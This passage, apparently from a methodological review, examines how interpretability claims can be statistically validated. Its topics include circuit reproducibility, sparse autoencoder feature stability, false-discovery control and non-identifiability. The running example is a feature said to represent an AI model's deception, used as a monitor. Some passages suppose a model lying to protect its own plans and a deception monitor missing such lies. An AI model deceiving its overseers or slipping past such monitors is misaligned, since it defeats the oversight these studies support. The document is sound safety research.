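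Bayat Makou and colleagues also report raw agreement, which was 78% to 93% in the four larger models, where the circuits' average accuracy was 88% to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of examples if each were 88% accurate, and on 92% if each were 96% accurate. The raw agreement is therefore about what chance would produce, and it can't show that the circuits make the same errors. The transfer results and the experiments that swapped internal representations between word-frequency ranges support their argument better.

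The two studies also selected very different circuits. In the copying study, every circuit in the larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's study, a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, little better than guessing between two names. Such circuits can disagree because they fail at the task, rather than because they perform it differently. However, this doesn't explain the low kappa of the larger, more accurate circuits.

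A researcher who claims that particular edges matter needs to show that repeated searches find those edges. If the claim is that a circuit performs a certain computation, it is more useful to test the circuit from each search on the inputs used in the other searches and compare the errors. Neither test rules out non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria.

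### Do SAE features reappear?

F came from one trained SAE, so the random seed is another context in which the finding might fail. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction was similar enough, with a cosine of at least 0.7. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

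On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them also did much less damage to the model's predictions. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

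As a group, the unstable features covered a similar region of activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. However, each SAE divided that region into different features. If F failed to reappear in another SAE, the model might still represent deception, with that SAE spreading it over several features. F's absence would undermine the claim about F but not a claim about the region.

Seed consistency can also expose spurious features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

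Features with similar directions can have different causal effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched features between SAEs trained from different seeds, ablated each feature and its match separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model and SAE, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li used an SAE with random directions or shuffled the matches.

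Li studied image models, so the rates may not apply to language models. The 2,560 pairs in each setting also came from only 640 features in five SAEs, so they are far from independent.

Part of the result is geometric and should apply more widely. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the relative error between two matched features is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ now measures how similarly they are active across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Li found that requiring this error to be at most 0.25 predicted the output test's result correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting. For a given c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². With a cosine of 0.7, it is 0.51 even if the features are active on exactly the same inputs. Two features can therefore match by Gerasimov and colleagues' rule without having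 nearly the same effect when ablated.

Good benchmark scores don't guarantee matching features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a strict match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The comparison varied the amount of data but not the seed, so it doesn't show how well two fully trained SAEs would match.

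The team studying F could train several new SAEs with different random seeds, find F's closest match in each, and repeat the selectivity and ablation tests. They could then apply the partial conjunction test, treating each seed as a context.

### Does one feature have the same effect everywhere?

Hoang and colleagues tested whether a single feature's effect is the same across prompts. They removed the feature wherever it was active in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. If the feature had one consistent effect, these changes would point in nearly the same direction.

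In three SAEs, Hoang and colleagues selected features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data to analyse, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Another 2,032 (19%) had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of 239 features selected for tasks such as copying words or applying rules from the prompt, three had a consistent direction.

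This is a stricter kind of consistency than F needs. A feature that helps the model copy a word must favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the next-token scores should vary even if its role doesn't. Ablating the selected features together reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by 4 to 82 percentage points, and always by more than the average drop from ablating similarly active random features. Different lies require different words, so the team should measure F's consistency by the change in deceptive answers.

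## How can a false claim pass every criterion?

The 5% limit on false positives in an intersection-union test assumes that the team chose its feature before testing it, that each test is valid, and that the tests measure what the claim is about. Any of these assumptions can fail without any sign in the p-values. For example, F came from a dictionary of thousands of features, and the team probably looked through many of them before choosing it.

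Numbers below without a named source are worked examples. They assume that features and tests are independent unless the text says otherwise.

### Searching a whole dictionary

Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features. Twenty of them meet all three criteria, 200 are near-misses that meet exactly two, and the rest meet none. The team tests every feature on every criterion at the 5% level, with 80% power.

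| Features | Number | Chance of passing all three tests | Expected number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet all three criteria | 20 | 51.2% | 10.2 |
| Meet two | 200 | 3.2% | 6.4 |
| Meet none | 16,164 | 0.0125% | 2.0 |

The team accepts about 19 features, and 45% of them are false. This percentage is the false discovery rate, which the 5% significance level does not limit. Near-misses make up about 1% of the dictionary but three-quarters of the false claims.

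Even with enough data to detect every real effect, the team would accept 12 false claims along with 20 true ones, because 5% of the near-misses would still pass.

Sharing prompts between the tests makes the search produce many more false claims. If the test statistics have a correlation of 0.5, about 80 of the worthless features pass instead of two, and the team accepts about 12 true claims and 90 false ones. This correlation cannot raise the false positive rate above 5% for a single feature chosen in advance, but in a search of 16,164 worthless features, a small increase in the pass rate can add more false claims than there are true ones.

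### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of features, so a feature passes only if its largest p-value is below about 0.000003. The chance of accepting even one false claim is then at most 5%. With the original amount of data, though, each test would detect a real effect only about 2% of the time, and the team would almost certainly accept no claims.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction, meant to limit the false discovery rate. If the team accepts every feature whose largest p-value is at most t, it assumes that up to 16,384 × t of them could be false. The team then uses the highest t at which this number is no more than, say, 10% of the features accepted.

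This is safe but wasteful, because the largest of three p-values is rarely small for a feature that fails everything. At t = 0.05, the procedure allows for 819 false claims, when the real number in this example is about eight. A better approximation for this dictionary is

expected false claims ≈ 200t + 16,164t³.

The first term comes from the near-misses, which need luck to pass only one test, and the second comes from the worthless features, which need luck to pass all three. Suppose the team uses 75 prompts per test and the standardised effects are 0.5. The standard procedure then accepts about five of the 20 true features, and only about one in 2,000 of its claims is false. If the team knew the formula above, it could raise t to about 0.011 and accept about 19 of the 20 while keeping the false discovery rate at 10%.

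### Estimating how many candidates fail everything

The team doesn't know how many near-misses its dictionary contains, but geneticists have developed ways to estimate such numbers. They often want to know whether an exposure affects an outcome through an intermediate step, called a mediator. For example, smoking might change a chemical mark on DNA, which might then affect lung function. A mark is a mediator only if both links are real, so a candidate can fail on the first link, the second or both. A study may test hundreds of thousands of marks. The usual test takes the larger of the two links' p-values. Dai and Wang (2022) describe it as an intersection-union test in *HDMT*, a guide to a software package for this problem.

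The package implements a method from Dai, Stanford and LeBlanc (2022), in *A Multiple-Testing Procedure for High-Dimensional Mediation Hypotheses*. It estimates the share of candidates that fail only the first link (π₀₁), only the second (π₁₀), or both (π₀₀). In a large sample, the share of all candidates that are false and have a larger p-value of at most t is then

(π₀₁ + π₁₀)t + π₀₀t².

The gain depends on how many candidates fail both links. In Dai and Wang's prostate cancer example, an estimated 43% of candidates fail only one of the links, 3% fail only the other, and 50% fail both. At t = 0.01, the formula gives 0.47%, about half the 1% that the standard procedure assumes. In another study of DNA marks, *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 87% of candidates failed both links and about 8% failed only one. The formula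 then gives 0.09%, less than a tenth of the standard figure.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing for Causal Mediation Effects*, use the same three shares differently. The right p-value would be the first if a candidate could fail only on the first link, the second if it could fail only on the second, and the square of the larger if it failed on both. Their test averages these three values, weighted by the estimated shares. They report that it controls false positives and has more power than the usual test. But Du and colleagues point out that nobody has established how this average behaves when no single kind of failure dominates. In their simulations with many near-misses, the method of Dai and colleagues was the only one of six that kept false positives at the intended level throughout.

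Du and colleagues' simulations also show that estimating the shares adds power only by changing how far down the list of candidates a researcher goes. When they used the known truth to set every method's false discovery rate to 5%, Dai and colleagues' method found no more true mediators than the ordinary test based on the larger p-value, because both rank the candidates in the same order. Estimating the shares therefore cannot separate a near-miss from a true candidate with the same largest p-value.

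A team that wanted to use these methods on an SAE would need several assumptions to hold:

- The p-values for different criteria must be independent when the candidate fails. This follows from the regressions in mediation studies, but the interpretability team would have to use separate prompts for each criterion.
- When a criterion fails, its p-value must be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Duplicated prompts or a badly chosen null hypothesis would distort the estimated shares as well as the tests.
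- The candidates must not be too strongly correlated. Du and colleagues warn that none of the six methods works with correlated mediators. Lin (2026), in *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*, found that a procedure based on the method of Dai and colleagues controlled false discoveries less well when effects were weak and candidates strongly correlated.

When mediators are correlated, a regression on one mediator at a time can attribute another's effect to it. Ablating a feature directly avoids that error, but SAE features often overlap, which would still make the estimated shares less certain.

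Near-misses may also be too rare to estimate accurately. A common method estimates how many features fail a criterion by doubling the number of p-values above 0.5. With 16,384 features, this estimate has a standard error of about 127, which is large compared with 200 near-misses. If the team estimated only 50 near-misses, it would set t at about 0.033, and 26% of its accepted claims would be false instead of 10%. With three criteria, the team must also estimate seven kinds of false candidate, compared with three in mediation studies.

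### Knockoffs for SAE features

In November 2025, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a different method for controlling false discoveries to SAE features. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels the features are supposed to predict. The copies have the same correlations with each other as the originals, and each copy has the same correlations with the other original features as its own original does. It can therefore serve as a control for that feature:

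1. Train a classifier on the original features and their knockoffs together.
2. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
3. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is no more than the target false discovery rate.
4. Select the features with W ≥ t.

A feature that adds no new information for the classifier is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score at least t below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many such features score at least t above theirs.

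Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The labels marked 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Of the 512 features with the highest average activation, the method selected 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The rule implies that at most 11 features scored lower than their knockoffs by the same threshold, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 10%.

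The paper describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but the method doesn't show that. It limits false positives but not false negatives, so an unselected feature may have had an effect too weak to detect. The 10% limit on false positives applies to the average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 features are false.

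Even that average guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximated the activations as normally distributed when generating the knockoffs. In the usual SAE designs, activations are mostly zero and never negative, so a classifier might tell the original features from the knockoffs for reasons unrelated to sentiment. The results also come from a single random draw of knockoffs.

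Restricting the analysis to 512 features did not bias the tests, because the choice did not depend on the labels. But the results do not cover the other 32,256 features, which could easily include one for something rare, such as lying.

Most importantly for F, Enkhbayar tested only whether features were associated with the labels, and acknowledges that association doesn't establish a causal role. A team could use knockoffs to choose candidates for ablation, but the 10% target would not apply to the joint claim.

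### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose the team measures the selectivity of all 16,384 features on one set of prompts, picks the highest, and reports its p-value from the same prompts. Even if no feature is selective, the highest score will typically be about four standard errors above zero, with a p-value of around 0.00004, so the selectivity test will pass almost every time. The test's 5% level applies to a feature chosen without looking at its score, but the team chose this one because its score was the highest.

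Choosing a feature for its score on one criterion can also make it more likely to falsely pass criteria that played no part in the choice. If the selectivity and causal tests share prompts and their statistics have a correlation of 0.5, the prompts that made the chosen feature look selective will also tend to make it look causal. A chosen feature that is neither selective nor causal then passes the causal test about 65% of the time. If the consistency test also shares the prompts, with the same correlation, a chosen feature that meets none of the criteria passes all three tests nearly half the time.

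Keeping whichever layer, steering strength or activity cutoff gives the clearest result can make a false claim pass, just as reporting only the best of several comparisons can. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites brain-imaging work in which neuroscientists made the same mistake by choosing and measuring effects on the same data, which produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

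Held-out data restores the guarantee. The team makes all its choices on one set of prompts and runs the tests on another, independent set. The second set had no influence on which feature the team chose, so the test has its usual 5% chance of passing a feature that doesn't meet the criterion. This is true for every feature the team might have chosen, so it is also true on average.

Retesting is also an efficient way to search. If the team retests the 19 features from the earlier dictionary search on 39 new prompts per criterion, with standardised effects of 0.5, it can expect to accept about eight of the ten true features and 0.3 of the eight false ones. The false discovery rate falls from 45% to about 3%. Testing the whole dictionary at the strict threshold of 0.000003 would take about 143 prompts per test to reach the same 80% joint power for each true feature, and the causal criterion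 alone would require more than two million ablated runs.

The held-out set should not contain rewordings of prompts from the search set, because an accident of wording that favoured a feature in one set will favour it in the other. The team should therefore keep all prompts from the same template in one set. It also has to count its attempts on the held-out set, because if it keeps trying features until one passes, the held-out prompts gradually become part of the search.

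Some methods can safely use the same data for selection and testing. Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, explain that selection distorts a test only if the two statistics are dependent when the null hypothesis is true, and they construct a pair that is approximately independent in large samples. If p₁ is the smaller of a candidate's two p-values and p₂ the larger, the two stages use

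screening value = 1 − (1 − p₁)² and test value = (p₂ − p₁)/(1 − p₁).

When both links fail, p₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between p₁ and 1, so its relative position in that range is independent of p₁. A candidate with p-values of 0.001 and 0.02 has a screening value of 0.002 and a test value of 0.019. One with p-values of 0.400 and 0.401 has a misleadingly small test value of 0.0017, but the screening would eliminate it first because its screening value is 0.64. The screening removes most candidates that fail both links, so the second stage needs a less severe correction. The method handles only two criteria and needs independent p-values, so F's team would probably find held-out prompts easier to use.

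### A flaw that every test shares

Held-out data doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the original data. Suppose the team gets the model to lie by asking it to play a dishonest character, and gets honest answers by asking ordinary questions. A feature that responds to role-play would be active on the lies and inactive on the honest answers. Ablating it might make the model drop the character and answer truthfully. Rewording the prompts would change neither result if the role-play remained.

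Such a feature meets all three criteria as the team measured them, so its small p-values are not due to chance. It becomes more likely to pass as the team collects more data. If the dictionary contained 30 such features, about 15 would pass the first search, which is more than all the false claims due to chance, and those 15 would also pass the held-out tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

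- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, seed or settings, or the researcher did not correct for a search.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind considered fits poorly. For example, no single feature may account for much of the model's lying.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about, as in the role-play example.

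Larger samples and stricter thresholds mainly reduce the first problem. The second should lead to a poor score if the team has required a large enough effect. The last two can remain no matter how many tests the claim passes.

The paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of locations tested. Its demonstration with a randomised BERT model involves two of the problems. The scattered correlations with sentiment are estimation errors, which a standard correction should remove, according to the paper. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. Random layers preserve some information about which words are in a review, and words like "awful" are informative, so the probe's success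 is real but isn't evidence that the network computes sentiment.

### Testing against a system without the mechanism

The proposed remedy is the computational null. The researcher runs the complete analysis on several systems that lack the claimed mechanism, then ranks the real model's score among theirs, as F's team ranked F among random directions. With 20 null systems, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

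*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments that each compare a trained model with 100 randomised versions. On film reviews, probes beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised versions. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The input embeddings, which were not randomised, explained about 45% of the variation, and the activations still explained about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The trained model's last layers explained significantly more than that, which is evidence that its layers add spatial structure, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

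F's team would have to choose its null systems carefully. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so it cannot lie, and ablating a feature cannot make it lie less. Beating such a model on the causal criterion would therefore prove very little. The paper lists alternatives that disrupt less of the model, including randomising a single block, rotating the activations at one layer, shuffling the labels, and using a partly trained checkpoint. Several of these take no more compute than running the model once.

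Running the entire search on each null system also reproduces the effects of picking the best feature and reusing data. If the pipeline accepts 19 features in the real model and 15 in a typical null system, most of the 19 claims are suspect, whatever their p-values.

A system with nothing to find represents only the case where a candidate fails every criterion. A feature that beats this baseline may still fail some of them. For example, randomising the weights would not expose a role-play feature mistaken for one that represents lying, because the trained model does represent role-play and the random one does not. To catch that error, the team needs prompts that separate role-play from lying, such as prompts that elicit honest answers in character and lies outside any role.

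### Several explanations can fit equally well

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In this network, 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

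They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. They tested each possible match by changing an internal value in both the algorithm and the network and comparing the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. An analyst who stopped after finding one match would have had an explanation with a perfect score, even though a contradictory explanation also scored perfectly.

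The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny and perform artificial tasks, so the counts are weak evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show that it does.

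A still simpler example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this affects a joint test. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B. Its output is 1 if either component is 1. The table compares three possible circuits, setting any component outside the circuit to 0:

| Circuit | Same output as the network | No smaller circuit works | Correct when A is forced to 1 | Correct when B is forced to 1 |
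|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B only | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | no | yes | yes |

Two circuits meet the faithfulness and minimality criteria but give different accounts of the network. A preference for simplicity doesn't favor either one, because A and B are interchangeable. The interventions show that only the third circuit describes the whole network, but it fails the minimality criterion. A team that required all four criteria would accept none of the three. Ablating A or B alone would also have no effect, so both would wrongly fail a test of necessity.

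In this example, it is obvious which interventions distinguish the explanations. But in a language model, a backup component may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal it.

### Unstated assumptions

A causal test supports a claim about a mechanism only with extra assumptions, such as that no other pathway produced the effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state them. They give these examples of common evidence and what it leaves untested:

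| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations with those from another prompt | the output changes | the change did not pass through a normally dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with an SAE feature | behaviour changes | the feature is one of the model's own units, not an arbitrary way of dividing up its activations |
| Matching a network to an algorithm | both respond alike to interventions | the search did not find a spurious match |
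| Probing followed by ablation | performance falls | the information is concentrated in the ablated part, and the ablation removed all of it |

The second assumption matters for F. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, which found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Some features in the larger SAE also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. Whether F appears may therefore depend on the SAE's size as well as its random seed.

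Lin and Liu first examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Two coders then assessed 30 papers, and neither found a dedicated section. Depending on how strictly Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a good score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen a section in the body. The coding of the first ten papers is more informative because it included a search of the main text, but only one person did it. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and the two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26). The audit shows that prominent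 papers have omitted these assumptions, but not how common the omission is.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. They cite a dispute over a method that finds and edits directions in a model's activations. Critics showed that such edits can work through normally dormant pathways. Defenders replied that researchers could still use the edits to predict and change the model's behaviour, which was the method's purpose.

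This reply holds for some claims about F but not others. If held-out tests show that F's activity predicts lies on a certain kind of prompt, a monitor can use F there, even if ten other features would predict them equally well. If ablating F reduces lying on those prompts, that remains true whatever other pathways exist. The role-play feature could be useful both for monitoring and for reducing lying, as long as the team described the prompts and did not call it a deception feature.

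The reply doesn't support the claim that F is the only mechanism behind the model's lies, or that a model without F cannot lie. In the example with A and B, each component perfectly predicts the output, but removing one leaves the behaviour intact. To be assured that no other route to deception remains, a safety team would have to search for other routes directly.

A claim about new situations can also pass every criterion and still be false, because two explanations that agree on every tested prompt can make different predictions elsewhere. The existing evidence doesn't favor either one. For example, a monitor based on F might work on role-play but miss a model that lies to protect its own plans.

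A test of usefulness also needs a suitable control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours judging explanations by their usefulness, but warns that a practical benchmark without a null or a measure of uncertainty can still reward a spurious explanation. If F catches 80% of lies, the team still has to check how many a random feature or a simple text-only classifier would catch.

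## Should every criterion be required, or only enough of them?

F's team accepts its claim only if all three tests pass. *MechRL* (2026) similarly requires that a circuit contains the components earlier researchers found, that ablating it destroys the behaviour, and that a random circuit of the same size doesn't work. Other researchers average several scores, require a set number of passes, test in a fixed order, or award a grade that rises with the evidence. These rules differ in how many true claims they miss and how many false ones they accept, so the best choice depends on what people will do with the claim.

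Numbers below without a named source are worked examples, and they assume independent tests.

### Averages and harmonic means

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, scored ten neurons in CLIP, a 2021 image model. Selectivity measures how well a neuron's activation separates images of its concept from other images. Causal impact measures how far silencing or doubling the neuron shifts the model's representation of an image. Robustness measures how little the neuron's activation changes when the images are distorted. One version of Bocini's overall score is the average of these three. The last three columns below are new calculations from four of the neurons' scores:

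| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Average | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic alphabet | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Fashion model | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Sailboat | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Puppies | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

All ten neurons scored about 1 on selectivity, so none could average less than 0.33 across the three criteria, even with zeros on the other two. The fashion-model neuron has a higher average score than the sailboat neuron, although distorting the images changed the fashion-model neuron's average activation by a factor of at least seven.

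The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It gives low scores more weight and puts the sailboat neuron ahead. Canby and colleagues used it to combine the completeness and selectivity of an edit. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its average is 0.5 but its harmonic mean is 0. Khorasani and colleagues still used this measure in 2026.

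A harmonic mean can also hide a weak criterion, though less completely than an arithmetic mean can. If no score can exceed 1, three scores with an arithmetic mean of 0.6 can include a zero, while three with a harmonic mean of 0.6 can include a score as low as 0.33.

Both kinds of mean also assume that the scores share a scale. By Bocini's formula, the puppies neuron's causal score of 0.20 means that changing one neuron out of 2,560 shifted the image's representation by about 22%. That may be enough for some claims, even though 0.20 looks like a poor score. A team that sets a separate standard for each criterion has to decide how large an effect its claim needs, but it can avoid that decision by averaging.

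Bocini reports that the average predicts how reliably people recognise a neuron's concept better than selectivity does, but selectivity hardly varied across the ten neurons, so it could not have predicted much. The average's rank correlation with human recognition was 0.33, with a p-value of 0.35. Bocini recommends reporting the separate scores alongside the average.

### Two passes out of three

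Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates, of which 100 meet all three criteria, 400 meet only two, and 500 meet none. Each test has 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| Passes required | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 51 | 13 | 20% |
| Two | 90 | 266 | 75% |
| One | 99 | 456 | 82% |

Here a claim counts as true only if the candidate meets all three criteria. Under the two-pass rule, the team accepts 66% of candidates that meet only two, because passing the tests for those two is enough.

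Relaxing the rule from three passes to two adds the candidates that pass exactly two tests, about 38 true and 253 false. The looser rule is therefore better only if missing a true claim is more than about 6.6 times as bad as accepting a false one. Relaxing it again, to one pass, adds about 10 true claims and 190 false ones, so missing a true claim would have to be about 20 times as bad.

Lim and colleagues used something like the one-pass rule to build their list of 112 deception features. They added a feature if steering it flipped the model's answer from deceptive to honest or the reverse, and they repeated the search on several prompts. If a worthless feature had a 5% chance of flipping the answer to each prompt, it would have a 40% chance of being added to the list after ten prompts.

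The figure of 6.6 depends on the mix of candidates and the power of each test. With 40 near-misses instead of 400, it falls to about 0.7, so the looser rule is better even if a missed claim does slightly less harm than a false one. If the team collects 56% more data for each test, the strict rule accepts 80 true claims and 17 false ones, and the figure rises to about 18.

Of the 266 false claims under the two-pass rule, 262 concern candidates that really meet two criteria. Those 262 claims would be true if the team used a partial conjunction test and claimed only that each candidate meets at least two criteria.

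### Fixed orders and graded verdicts

Some researchers propose testing the criteria in a fixed order. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) sets out five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, finding candidate features, testing their causal effects, testing robustness, and measuring how well the features work as monitors. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes three: making a prediction and testing it on models not used to form it, intervening on the mechanism, and checking that the claim holds on new kinds of data.

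If a claim still has to pass every test, the order of the tests doesn't affect which claims the team accepts, but running them in sequence lets the team drop each candidate at its first failure. If the 400 near-misses are split equally between the three criteria, the team runs about 1,490 tests instead of 3,000.

A fixed order also lets the team make partial claims safely. The team tests each criterion at the 5% level, stops at the first failure, and claims only the criteria F passed before that. If F doesn't meet some of the criteria, the team can claim too much only if F wrongly passes the test for the first one it doesn't meet, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that if F fails an early test, even by chance, the team can't claim any of the later criteria.

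Munigety's results are a reason not to start with a very strict test of selectivity. Among GPT-2 Small features that responded selectively to particular names, the more selective ones tended to have less causal effect (a correlation of −0.56). A team that kept only the most selective features could therefore discard those with the largest effects. Ablating fifteen of the name features together still left the model right on 98% of the prompts.

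Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, gives a graded verdict instead of a score. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page describes five tiers:

- Proposed: the claim is precise and testable, and there is at least one measurement, but no causal evidence.
- Causally suggestive: disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour by more than disrupting a random control of the same size.
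- Mechanistically supported: the mechanism is also sufficient and specific, and the result holds across at least two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds.
- Triangulated: methods with different assumptions support the same account.
- Validated: the account is complete within a stated scope and has made a successful quantitative prediction.

A claim must meet every condition of a tier to reach it, so strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for missing evidence of another. Two verdicts fall outside the ranking, one for claims the evidence contradicts and one for claims it cannot separate from their rivals. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* page argues that a single score would hide such differences, and that a causally suggestive result is worth following up without exaggerating it.

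F could pass all three of its team's tests and still be graded only "causally suggestive". In the earlier invented example, F alone reproduced a tenth of the model's deceptive answers, which is far from sufficient. Readers would learn more from the grade than from "F passed".

The scheme's tiers have no error rates, so a reader can't tell how often a worthless circuit would reach each one. The pages also disagree. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* page ranks "mechanistically supported" above "triangulated", the reverse of the order above. It also says that no published paper has reached the top tier, while the page on verdicts puts a 2023 study of a toy model there.

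*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a checklist. Such a tool could quickly find missing tests, but it might treat evidence from 20 prompts the same as evidence from 2,000.

### Claims that reassure and claims that warn

Manufacturers have a long-standing way of thinking about the two kinds of error. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. Suppose a good batch has 1% defective items and a bad one has 5%:

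| Items inspected | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 26% | 4% |
| 100 | 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 3 | 2% | 26% |
| 200 | 4 | 5% | 3% |

With 100 items, changing the number of allowed defects only shifts risk from one side to the other. Inspecting 200 can reduce both.

People who rely on a reassuring claim, such as "this monitor detects deception", are in the buyer's position. If the claim is false, they may miss deception for as long as they trust the monitor. If the team rejects a good monitor, its developers have to do more testing, and everyone else keeps the safeguards they already had. Rejecting a true claim is therefore unlikely to do 6.6 times as much harm as accepting a false one, so the strict rule is appropriate.

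Errors have different consequences when the claim is a warning, such as "this feature may drive deception". A false warning wastes researchers' time, while a missed one could leave a dangerous mechanism in a deployed model. If a false lead takes up two days and a missed real one eventually takes up 30, the ratio is 15, and the two-pass rule is better for the 1,000 candidates above.

Follow-up also corrects many of the errors. Suppose the team treats the 356 candidates that pass at least two tests as leads, then retests them on new data with enough power to accept 80% of the true ones. If candidates must pass all three tests this time, the team accepts about 72 true claims and 11 false ones, compared with 51 and 13 under the strict rule alone. The loose rule works well here because the team doesn't treat leads as established results.

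The strict rule limits the rate of false warnings to 5% for any one candidate, but it doesn't limit the rate of missed warnings, which is 49% in this example. A safety team that wants to limit missed warnings should instead treat F as a possible danger until an equivalence test shows that F's effect on deception is negligible.

Costs can also guide the choice of alarm threshold once a monitor is in use. Munigety imagines a system that drafts replies to customers, with errors in 2% of drafts. It assumes, without measuring, that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42. An alarm is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.42/50.42, or about 0.8%. In Munigety's simulation, the best monitor cost $8.96 per 1,000 replies, compared with $1,000 for no monitor. A fairer baseline is to flag every reply, since the 2% error rate is already above the threshold. That would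 cost only about $412 per 1,000 replies.

### Three published claims

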